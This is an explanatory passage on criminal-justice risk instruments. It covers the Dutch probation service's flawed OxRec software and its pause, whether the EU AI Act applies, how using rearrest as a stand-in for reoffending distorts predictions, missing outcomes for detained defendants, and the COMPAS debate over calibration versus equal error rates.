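To see how much all this mattered, the inspectors ran a computer simulation. They listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all, and calculated the risk for each one twice, once as the developers had intended and once as the service's software did it. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* gives these results:

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
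|---|---|---|
| Correct risk label | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Risk label too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Risk label too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average error where risk was too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average error where risk was too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The percentage was wrong for every combination, sometimes by more than 15 points, but an error changes the risk label only if it moves the percentage across a cut-off. Understating a true figure of 53% by five points turns "high" into "medium", while the same error at 45% leaves the label at "medium". The errors for violence were smaller because the two formulas the software swapped are more alike for violent offences.

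The simulation counts every combination of answers once, however rare it is. A married woman of 60 with a high income, a drug problem and two years in prison for violence counts as much as a single, unemployed man of 22 who has just been arrested. The 21% in the table is therefore the share of combinations that got a wrong label, and the share of real people who did could be well above or well below it.

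The direction of the errors is even less certain. The Inspectorate says that correct use would mostly have produced higher estimates, and the simulated risk of general reoffending was too low in 75% of combinations. That figure may reflect how OxRec groups time in detention. Three of its four categories cover six months or more, so people detained that long would make up about three-quarters of a list of every combination, and the swap lowered their estimated risk. The real caseload also includes suspects and people with sentences outside prison, whose estimated risk the swap raised. If they were a large part of it, overstated risks may have been much more common than in the simulation, and perhaps more common than understated ones.

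The Inspectorate did not study how the errors affected officers' advice or courts' decisions, but it found reasons to think that officers took OxRec seriously. The software showed officers its result just before asking for their own judgement, and their judgement matched it in 78% of cases. Officers heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. Some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said that they gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment and that it could settle the matter when they were in doubt. Others said they could depart from it.

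The 78% doesn't measure OxRec's influence, because officers and the instrument relied on many of the same facts and would often have agreed anyway. But OxRec's estimates did reach the courts, as the inspectors found references to them in 97 published rulings.

### Neighbourhood and income

Two of the inputs are open to a different objection, even if every entry is accurate. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The minister responsible replied that the score reflected a suspect's social and economic position, not ethnicity. The probation service said that OxRec had no question about ethnicity. Neither reply answered his objection, because a neighbourhood can reflect both a person's social and economic position and their ethnicity.

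The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, lists neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. Its standards allow an agency to use such facts only if they improve the predictions substantially, no reasonable alternative exists and the benefits outweigh the harm. The agency must also keep monitoring the results. The service had never compared OxRec with a version that left out neighbourhood and income. The Inspectorate concluded that the way the service used them was unlawful.

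The service defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it typically changed the predicted chance by no more than 2%. If so, the score does little harm to most people, though it could still move someone from 49% to 51% and from "medium" to "high". But such a small effect also weakens the case for keeping the score, since it can hardly improve the predictions much. Nobody knows how much income affects the predictions.

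*Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), a written exchange in parliament, addresses the opposing concern that removing such facts would put the public at risk. Coenradie, a member of parliament, asked whether neighbourhood, income and education are statistically linked to reoffending, and whether ignoring them could make the estimates less realistic. Van Bruggen, the junior justice minister, said yes to both. She added that group differences do not automatically amount to discrimination, since men and women also differ in how often they reoffend, but that an agency must justify using them. The service would remove a fact only if it led to an unjustified distinction.

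A statistical link alone is a weak justification for using a fact, because any fact that correlates with both ethnicity and arrest will have one. The more useful test is how much worse the predictions become without that fact. Coenradie asked about that too, and Van Bruggen declined to comment ahead of the service's review. The service has been collecting OxRec answers since 2018, so the comparison should be possible.

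### Does the EU's AI Act apply?

The Inspectorate also considered whether OxRec falls under the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Here "high-risk" describes the system, not the person it scores. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess how likely a person is to offend.

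The probation service said that OxRec was not AI, because it does not keep learning while in use. The Inspectorate answered that the law does not require a system to keep learning. A computer derived OxRec's weights from data about prisoners whose later offences were known, and the Inspectorate regards this as machine learning. In its view, if an officer did not make the final assessment, OxRec would come close to predicting crime from a personal profile alone, which the law bans. As an existing system, OxRec would have to meet most of the law's requirements from 2 August 2030.

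The Inspectorate held, however, that the service's other risk instruments, STATIC-99R and two related ones, were not AI, because people had devised their scoring rules. These instruments estimate the risk that men suspected or convicted of sexual offences will offend again. Staff score them by adding up whole points for each answer.

In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (2026), published in the Dutch law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues question how firmly the Inspectorate drew this line. They agree that a system need not keep learning to count as AI, and they find the argument about OxRec persuasive at first sight. But OxRec uses a statistical method from the 1970s for estimating how long patients survive. OxRec's developers chose which facts to include and how to combine them, and the computer calculated only the weights. A neural network, by contrast, can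 learn from the data that, say, young people with many convictions form a separate group.

This difference does not settle the matter either, because some simple spam filters also learn only weights, and computer scientists still call them machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues think the name depends partly on who is using the method and for what, and OxRec's purpose is prediction, which the law lists as a typical product of AI. The European Commission's guidelines lean towards a broad reading, but they are not binding and a narrower reading is defensible, so the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

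They are less convinced by the exemption for STATIC-99R. The law excludes systems that only carry out rules laid down by people, but this exclusion seems meant for tasks like searching a database for last month's customers. STATIC-99R is also based on statistical research into past offenders. However, staff can fill in some instruments of this kind on paper, and a paper form is not a machine-based system. The law might therefore cover the same questions and points when staff use a computer but not when they use paper.

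A broad reading could bring ordinary statistics in schools, banks and hospitals under a law meant for artificial intelligence, while a narrow one could exempt scores that affect a person's liberty, which the law was explicitly meant to regulate. The dispute matters less for OxRec's worst faults. Swapped formulas do the same damage under either reading, and the ban on discrimination still applies. So does European privacy law, which required the service to assess privacy risks, something it had not done for any of its four risk instruments.

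### The pause

The Inspectorate told the probation service about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's response, announced the pause. Officers would still estimate the risk of reoffending, but a colleague, rather than OxRec, would check their work. The government wanted the service to resume using OxRec once it had made all the improvements, including a full check of the software.

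Members of parliament asked why this had taken so long and what harm the errors had done. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), the minister, Van Bruggen, explained that officers needed new working arrangements before they could do without OxRec. Struijs also asked how many serious violent offenders had got out early because of the errors. Van Bruggen replied that nobody could establish this, because officers had always made the final judgement and nobody could reconstruct what they would have thought with a different score. When Coenradie asked a similar question, Van Bruggen answered that she knew of no one who had demonstrably received a heavier sentence than they should have, which is little reassurance if nobody can trace the effects.

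If the service still has the answers its officers entered, it could run them through the correct formulas to count how many people received the wrong risk label and check whether the errors fell more heavily on some groups. The results would be incomplete because information on severe mental illness is missing, and they could not show what an officer would otherwise have advised. They would still describe actual people, rather than the 2.9 million possible people in the simulation.

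Van Bruggen told parliament to expect a progress report in autumn 2026. By early December there was no public sign of that report or OxRec's return.

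## Is rearrest an acceptable measure of reoffending?

Fixing OxRec's software would bring its percentages closer to the reoffending that Dutch authorities record, but they would still leave out offences that nobody reports or solves. Every risk instrument has this gap. Developers build and test instruments on a proxy for reoffending, usually a new arrest, a new conviction or a return to prison, as Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova explain in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020).

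### What the risk is a risk of

The choice of outcome decides who gets the highest score. Consider three invented defendants with invented chances of each outcome before trial:

| Outcome | Woman who shoplifts to buy drugs | Man who assaulted his partner | Man with no fixed address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| New arrest for violence | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Missed hearing | 20% | 5% | 45% |
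| Any new arrest or missed hearing | 60% | 29% | 56% |

Each row ranks the defendants differently, and an instrument could be perfectly calibrated for any row. The last row combines arrests and missed hearings into "pretrial failure" (the figures assume that the two are unrelated). It ranks the man who assaulted his partner lowest, although he is by far the most likely to hurt someone. A judge who reads only "high risk" cannot tell which outcome the instrument's developers chose.

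Convictions and returns to prison are also imperfect measures of reoffending. Convictions filter out weak accusations, but they leave out offenders whose cases fail, and researchers must wait for the courts to finish. A return to prison can follow a breach of parole conditions, such as a missed appointment, with no new crime, so return rates depend partly on how closely officers supervise people. If officers watch "high risk" people most closely, they will find more breaches among them, and the instrument will look more accurate than it is.

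Researchers who study the same instrument may count different things as reoffending. In its guide to COMPAS, Northpointe counts any new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) that ProPublica, the news organisation whose 2016 investigation started the dispute over COMPAS and race, counted arrests for which police take fingerprints and which lead to a charge. They also object that bail and parole decisions are supposed to depend on the danger of violent crime, whereas COMPAS estimates the chance of arrest for crimes in general. That is true of its main scale, but COMPAS also has a separate scale for violence.

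### The arithmetic of unequal detection

In the earlier example, an instrument calibrated to rearrest gave Northside twice the risk of Southside for the same conduct. A cut-off can turn that gap into different risk labels. Suppose 30% of the people on release in each neighbourhood commit a new offence, and police arrest 40% of these offenders in Northside and 20% in Southside. The rearrest rates are then 12% and 6%. If the cut-off for "high risk" is 10% and the instrument has no information except neighbourhood, it labels everyone in Northside "high risk" and nobody in Southside.

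Gaps of this size do occur, at least for drugs. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that black people make up 29% of drug arrests in the United States but only about 12.5% of illegal drug users. On those figures, police make nearly three times as many drug arrests per black user as per user of other races. The comparison is rough because some of the arrests are for selling.

It might seem that a careful analyst could spot the problem in the arrest data. But an arrest rate is the product of two numbers, the share of people who offend and the share of offenders whom police arrest, and the data contain only the product. All three of these explanations lead to the same records:

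| Explanation | Southside | Northside |
|---|---|---|
| Equal offending, unequal detection | 30% offend, police arrest 20% of them | 30% offend, police arrest 40% of them |
| Unequal offending, equal detection | 15% offend, police arrest 40% of them | 30% offend, police arrest 40% of them |
| More offending in Southside, much less detection | 60% offend, police arrest 10% of them | 30% offend, police arrest 40% of them |
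| Recorded rate in every case | 6% | 12% |

Any statistic calculated from the arrest records, including calibration and AUC, will be the same in all three cases. A larger sample would only make the 6% and 12% estimates more precise. To choose between the explanations, researchers need evidence from outside the records, such as surveys that ask people about crimes they have committed or experienced.

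Researchers can still work out how much undetected offending would overturn a finding. Fogliato and colleagues did this for ProPublica's data on COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where black and white defendants with the same score had similar chances of rearrest. To keep the calculation simple, they assumed that police had caught every black reoffender but missed some white ones. If just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without being caught, the scores would no longer pass a standard statistical test for equal calibration across the two groups. If police had missed no more than 10% of the white reoffenders at any score, it would take 30 undetected reoffenders for the scores to fail the test.

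These are worst cases, because the researchers placed the undetected offenders where they would most undermine the results. Failing the test also means only that a difference is probably not due to chance, and the difference can still be small. The results for accuracy are more troubling. The AUC for white defendants was about 0.69. If another 12% of white defendants had reoffended undetected, which would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51 (almost useless) to 0.84 (very good).

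Undetected offending can also make an instrument look worse than it is. In data from Pennsylvania, an instrument the researchers built overstated the risk of rearrest for white offenders compared with black offenders. If 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped detection, the same scores could have been equally well calibrated to actual reoffending for both groups. An agency that adjusted the scores to match arrest records would then introduce a bias.

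### When an extra input makes predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding a fact about a person to a risk model can make its predictions of reoffending worse when the model is trained on a proxy such as rearrest. Developers often include every fact they have because they expect extra information to improve the predictions or do little harm.

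Suppose two people, one from Northside and one from Southside, each have two past arrests. If police make an arrest for 40% of offences in Northside and 20% in Southside, two arrests suggest about 5 offences by the Northside resident and 10 by the Southside resident. Luck plays a part in any record, so both will probably be closer to the average in future. Say the average is 7 offences and each person moves halfway towards it. The Northside resident will then commit 6 offences and the Southside resident 8.5. At the same arrest rates, police will arrest the Northside resident 2.4 times on average and the Southside resident 1.7 times.

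So the person who offends less gets arrested more. An instrument that uses neighbourhood will predict the arrests better than one that doesn't, and will therefore rate the person who offends less as the higher risk. Without neighbourhood, it would at least give them the same rating.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule. Developers should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it goes with more of the recorded outcome but less of the true one, or the reverse. The reason lies in a short formula for how much the average squared error in predicting the true outcome changes when developers add the input:

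change in error = V − 2C

Among people who are otherwise alike, V is the variation that the new input adds to the predictions, and C is the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome. C is positive if the people with higher predictions actually offend more. V can't be negative, so the error must grow if the input changes the predictions at all and C is zero or below. The error also grows if C is positive but less than half of V, so the rule identifies the clearest cases but not every harmful input.

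In a more realistic example, the researchers used records of 25,918 felony arrests of black and white people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. A second model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The rearrests were real, but nobody knew who had reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions about the districts.

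The model without the district ranked people better by their simulated offending if those arrested in heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age and record, but the model with the district did better if they offended sufficiently more. Adding the district can therefore make the ranking worse, but whether it does so in this county depends on an assumption that arrest records cannot test.

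Their second example, from medicine, avoids this weakness because the data included the patients' later health as well as their costs. The researchers trained models to predict costs and used the models to pick out patients who would need extra care. A model that left out past costs and demographic data such as race found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

The Dutch probation service could test OxRec's neighbourhood score only against recorded reoffending. If Dutch police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, a score that predicts these records less well might predict actual reoffending better.

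### How large the distortion might be

In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much unequal detection affects instruments in use. They drew a random sample of 10,000 people from Harris County, Texas, court records for 1992 to 2012 and calculated four scores for each person: the PSA's scores for a new arrest and a new violent arrest, Virginia's pretrial score, and the British reconviction score OGRS3.

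The first comparison was between black and white people of the same sex and age band who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The two groups' scores were nearly the same, which is unsurprising because the instruments are based mainly on age and criminal record.

They then estimated how many offences the police had missed. For drugs and drink-driving they used a national survey in which people report their own conduct and arrests, and for violence, theft and similar crimes they used a national survey of victims. They divided arrests by the arrest rate to estimate total offences. If one group had 100 arrests for an offence and police made an arrest for 5% of such offences, the group had committed about 2,000, of which 1,900 went undetected. They assigned the undetected offences at random to people in each group, giving more to those who already had arrests for the same kind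 of crime. Finally, they compared black and white people again, matching them on estimated offences instead of arrests.

| Score | Gap with similar arrests | Gap with similar estimated offending |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| OGRS3 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Virginia's pretrial instrument | 2.8% | 10.7% |

The figures show how much higher black people scored, on average, than white people with similar estimated offending, as a percentage of each score's range. The PSA's new-arrest score runs from 1 to 6, so a gap of 7.1% is about a third of a point, equivalent to one in three black people scoring a full point higher. Dalton would have avoided the recommendation of a detention hearing if each of his two scores had been a point lower.

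The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The gap persisted when the researchers varied their assumptions about who had committed the undetected offences. But the arrest rates came from national surveys, and Harris County's may differ. The researchers also tested arrest rates for black people that were two to five times higher than their estimates, but they did not test equal rates for the two groups. Some of the gap might remain with equal rates, because random allocation is an imperfect way to match people on what they did. Results for Hispanic people were too unstable to rely on, partly because the victim survey included too few of them.

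Zilka and colleagues recommend giving less weight to arrests for offences such as drug possession, where detection probably differs most between groups. Their results offer some support for this, since the gap was smaller for the PSA's violence score than for its general one. They think drug and drink-driving arrests probably explain the difference.

### Is an arrest for violence a better measure?

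Many researchers have drawn a similar conclusion and test instruments only against arrests for violent crimes. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the case for doing so, then tests it. The racial mix of attackers described by victims of violence in national surveys roughly matches that of the people police arrest. Earlier studies of violent crimes known to the police found that black offenders were less likely to be arrested than white ones. Officers also have less freedom to overlook a stabbing than cannabis possession.

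The researchers examined almost 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states had recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each had one offender and one victim, both recorded as black or white. The share that led to an arrest was as follows:

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
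| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

The gaps are in the opposite direction from those for drugs. An instrument trained on these arrests would tend to understate the risk of violence from black offenders compared with white ones.

Much of the difference comes from where people live. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city, the rates for black and white offenders were similar. But about half of Tennessee's assaults with a black offender took place in Memphis, compared with only 5% of those with a white offender. Michigan has the same pattern, with an arrest rate of 20% in Detroit and 43% in the rest of the state. These are almost exactly the rates invented for Southside and Northside.

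Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why arrests are rarer in places with more black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes against black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data can't separate the two. Either way, an instrument built for the whole of Tennessee could rate a violent man in Memphis about half as risky as an equally violent man in Nashville. In most assaults the victim and offender are the same race, so the people left less protected by that mistake would mostly be black.

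Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, by contrast, consider arrests for violent crime biased against black people too. Among other evidence, they cite a study by Lantz and Wenger for the estimate that police are more than twice as likely to arrest a black offender as a white one. That study compared black and white people who had committed a crime together and found a bias against the black offenders, although Fogliato and colleagues describe the difference as slight. Comparing partners in the same crime is a good way to detect discrimination by officers, because the place and circumstances are identical. But the 16-state data are more relevant to an instrument's errors, which depend on the overall chance of arrest, whatever the cause.

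Those data also have gaps. They cover only crimes that police knew about, and victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. Most Hispanic people appear in the data as white. The researchers also found that the link between race and arrest changed direction depending on the victim's race and the location, so no single correction would work everywhere.

The chance of arrest also depends on the type of offence. Police made an arrest in about a quarter of reported rapes but more than half of simple assaults. If two men are equally likely to reoffend, one by committing rape and the other by committing assault, an instrument that predicts any violent arrest will give the first a much lower risk. Predicting each type of crime separately would avoid comparing risks across offences, but would leave fewer cases to learn from.

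Arrest for a violent offence is therefore a better measure than arrest for any offence if the concern is over-policing of drugs and other minor offences. It is still a poor basis for comparing people from different cities, or people who commit different kinds of violence. Missed hearings do not depend on the police in this way, but they measure court attendance rather than danger.

### People whose outcomes nobody saw

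Even a perfect record of reoffending would not show the risk posed by everyone the instrument is supposed to assess, because courts detain some of them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that someone in jail cannot miss a trial and has little opportunity to commit a new crime. An instrument built only on data from released people estimates how people behave when a judge has already thought them safe enough to release, but the judge needs to know how any defendant would behave if released.

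The effect depends on why judges detained the others. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge detains 40 of them because of information missing from the files, such as a threat to a witness. Of the 60 released, six are arrested again, or 10%. If the judge chose well, perhaps 20 of the 40 detained people would also have been arrested if released. The true risk for people with this file is then 26%, but the instrument will estimate it at 10%. If the judge's extra information did not help predict rearrest, the detained people would have been no riskier than the others and 10% would be right. If the judge mostly detained the safer defendants, 10% would be too high.

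*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring what judges know can make both predictions and tests of them misleading. This omission can also distort comparisons between groups. If judges are stricter with black defendants and release only those who seem safest, the black defendants in the data will be unusually low-risk. An instrument trained on this data will understate the risk for black defendants as a whole. Heavier policing of black neighbourhoods raises the estimates, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

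About a third of people in pretrial detention in the United States are there because they cannot pay money bail, according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026). Whether their outcomes are missing therefore depends on their savings as well as on a judge's opinion.

Steging and Zbiegień tested what happens when developers fill the gap in different ways. They used 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from 2016 to 2020 to predict missed hearings. Only 0.01% of people whom judges had refused bail missed court, typically because of something as extreme as an escape or a death. The researchers compared five ways of treating detained people, each of which needs an assumption that nobody can check:

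| Treatment of detained people | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Keep their recorded attendance | All of them would have come to court if released |
| Count them as having missed court | None of them would have come |
| Leave them out | They are like the people who were released |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released people with similar cases | The data include everything that influenced who was released |
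| Give them the outcomes of similar released people | People with similar files behave alike |

The first treatment can lead an instrument to rate the people judges trusted least as the most reliable, since they always came to court. The second counts past detention as proof of risk, so any prejudice in the old decisions carries over into the new scores. Neither is believable, but Steging and Zbiegień suggest using the two as lower and upper limits to show how much the missing outcomes could matter.

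They trained three types of statistical model with each treatment, and the treatment changed the predictions more than the type of model did. The third and fourth treatments gave almost the same results. The test could not show which treatment was best, because that would require knowing what the detained people would have done.

Differences between judges provide some of the missing information. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes studies by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Lakkaraju and colleagues that relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Because of this assignment, a judge who releases 90% of defendants and one who releases 70% should have similar defendants on average. Researchers can take the people the lenient judge released, use a formula to select some of them for detention until only 70% of that judge's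 defendants remain released, and compare the results with the strict judge's. In these studies, formulas did better than some of the judges.

The method does not work for people whom every judge detains. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. If a court never releases such defendants, their risk has to be estimated from the outcomes of people charged with other offenses.

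Researchers sometimes cannot tell whose outcomes are missing. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), ProPublica's COMPAS data, which many fairness studies have relied on, do not clearly show who was detained before trial.

It is hard to say whether leaving people out of the data or mismeasuring their outcomes does more harm. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered seven data sets, including one on COMPAS, and measured how unfair the resulting predictions became. Removing members of a disadvantaged group did less harm than they had expected from earlier research. Changing some of that group's good outcomes to bad ones could do much more, especially when other inputs revealed who belonged to the group. This suggests that developers should worry first about uneven detection. But the experiment did not remove the riskiest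 people first, as judges try to do, so it probably understates how much detention harms the data.

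## Which differences between groups count as bias?

People would disagree about whether risk instruments treat groups equally even if rearrest measured reoffending perfectly, because equality can be defined in several ways and an instrument usually cannot meet every definition at once. The dispute over COMPAS, which began in 2016, made this problem widely known.

### What ProPublica found in Broward County

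*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared two people arrested near Fort Lauderdale, Florida, for stealing goods worth less than $90. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and black, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and dropped them when a woman ran after them. She had a record of juvenile misdemeanours. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden a score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

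One pair of cases proves little, since COMPAS ranked about a third of all such pairs in the county the wrong way round. The statistical evidence is in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The journalists obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They looked for a new arrest within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missed hearings. For the main comparison they had enough information on 7,214 people, and they counted both "medium" and "high" as a prediction of reoffending. Their counts give these figures:

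| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled "medium" or "high" | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled "medium" or "high", and three times as likely to have been labelled "high".

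Longer criminal records explain some of this gap but not all of it. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of past offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7.

Northpointe replied by pointing to the last row of the table, which shows that a new arrest followed a label of "medium" or "high" about equally often in both groups. Other researchers found the same when they checked individual scores. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that among people who scored 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants had a new arrest. The small differences that did exist were in the opposite direction to the bias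 ProPublica alleged. Of the people labelled "low", 35% of black defendants and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest, so the same label slightly understated the risk of arrest for black defendants.

Matias Barenstein's *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes a mistake ProPublica also made with its data. The journalists required two years of follow-up for people with no new arrest but not for people who had one. Someone they could follow for only 18 months therefore stayed in the data only if police arrested him again. This raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1% and made the positive predictive values too high. It barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

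### How both findings can be true

Both sides described the same people, and a short calculation connects their figures. Let p be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates.

The share of the group who have the outcome and a "high risk" label is p × (1 − FNR). For each of these people, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people with the label who do not have the outcome. With a PPV of 60%, for example, there are 40 mistaken labels for every 60 correct ones. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group who are wrongly labelled. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share of the group without the outcome, gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

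FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have different base rates of new arrest, but the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.4 in both. The label is then equally reliable in both groups and misses the same share of people who go on to have a new arrest.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, labelled "high risk" | 300 | 180 |
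| Labelled "high risk" with no new arrest | 200 | 120 |
| All people with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The first group has a larger number of mistaken "high risk" labels because more of its members are labeled "high risk". It also has fewer people without a new arrest, so the mistaken labels affect a larger share of them.

A more accurate instrument would narrow this gap. If the PPV rose to 0.9 in both groups, the false positive rates would be about 7% and 3%. But the first rate would still be 2.3 times the second, because the ratio depends only on the base rates when the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups.

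In Broward County, the different base rates explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. If the PPV had been 0.6 and the FNR 0.4 for both groups, base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants would have produced false positive rates of about 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 points. The actual gap was 21 points, mainly because COMPAS missed a much smaller share of the black defendants who had a new arrest than of the white defendants who did. At the same PPV, an instrument that identifies more of the people who will have a new arrest also wrongly labels more people high risk.

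### What the impossibility result rules out

When base rates differ, an instrument that makes mistakes cannot have the same positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

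- The scores are calibrated in each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the instrument predicts perfectly. They can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The proof applies to any method of scoring, so a judge who estimates risks unaided faces the same limit.

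Chouldechova points out that an agency can still equalize any two of the three error measures if it lets the third differ. If Broward County had lowered the false positive rate for black defendants to the white rate of 23% while keeping the positive predictive value equal, the false negative rate for black defendants would have risen from 28% to around 70%. If the county had instead given black defendants the same false positive and false negative rates as white defendants, 70% of black defendants labeled high risk would have had a new arrest, compared with 59% of white ones, so the label would have meant something different in each group.

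Chouldechova thinks the second option may sometimes be better, and that an agency could achieve it with a different cut-off for each group. Even a small difference in predictive value allows a much wider range of error rates. The impossibility result therefore does not show that a gap as large as Broward County's was inevitable. It also does not show which kind of equality matters most.

### The case for equal calibration

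The usual argument for calibration is practical. If a score of 7 meant a 70% chance of arrest for one group and a 50% chance for another, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently because of their group. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore consider calibration essential, though they think it may still be important to know when an instrument fails the other two conditions.

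COMPAS failed this test for sex in Broward County. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women labelled "high" had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who treated women and men with that label alike would have been too hard on the women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. An instrument has to take sex into account to fix this kind of unfairness, which is why Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, reject the idea that ignoring group membership is always fairer.

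Calibration is a weak safeguard against bias, because an instrument can be calibrated even when it ignores useful information. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups will be arrested again, and a court detains anyone with a risk of 30% or more. In the first group, the instrument uses criminal records to separate people with a 5% risk from an equal number with a 35% risk. In the second group, it ignores the records and gives everyone a score of 20%. Both sets of scores are calibrated, yet the court detains half of the first group and nobody in the second.

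Corbett-Davies and colleagues use an example like this to show how a malicious official could discriminate with calibrated scores and a single cut-off. The same thing can happen by accident if developers leave out facts that distinguish safer members of a group from riskier ones. Researchers need the inputs as well as the scores to detect this, but Northpointe keeps the COMPAS formula secret.

### The case for equal error rates

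Supporters of equal error rates focus on defendants who would not have reoffended. If two such defendants differ only in race, it seems unfair that one was twice as likely to get a damaging high-risk label. ProPublica argued in its answer to Northpointe that a test useful to judges looks very different to the defendants it misclassifies.

Chouldechova considers a court that jails everyone labelled "medium" or "high" for 30 days and releases everyone else at once. With the Broward County error rates, among defendants who would have had no new arrest, black defendants would spend an average of 13.5 days in jail and white defendants would spend 7. The difference is 30 days multiplied by the gap in false positive rates.

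The main objection to judging bias by false positive rates is that they depend on who else is in the group. If Broward County's police had arrested another 1,640 black people for trivial offences, COMPAS had labelled them all "low", and none had a new arrest, the false positive rate for black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 23%, the same as for white defendants. Yet none of the original defendants would have received a better label, and 1,640 more people would have been through the jail. Needless arrests can therefore narrow the gap in false positive rates, so that gap is a poor test of fairness when used alone.

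Corbett-Davies and Goel object more generally that if more people in one group have risks above the cut-off, that group will usually have a higher false positive rate, even when the instrument gets every individual's risk exactly right. Forcing the rates to match then means treating some lower-risk people as dangerous or some higher-risk people as safe. Mayson likewise objects that equalizing adverse predictions by race would turn a risk instrument into a way of ranking people within their own racial group.

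These objections show that unequal error rates do not prove an instrument is faulty. Even so, wrongful detention falls more heavily on one group, whatever the cause. If a court cannot reduce that burden by changing the instrument, it can still respond to risk with help instead of restraint, as Mayson proposes.

### One cut-off for everyone

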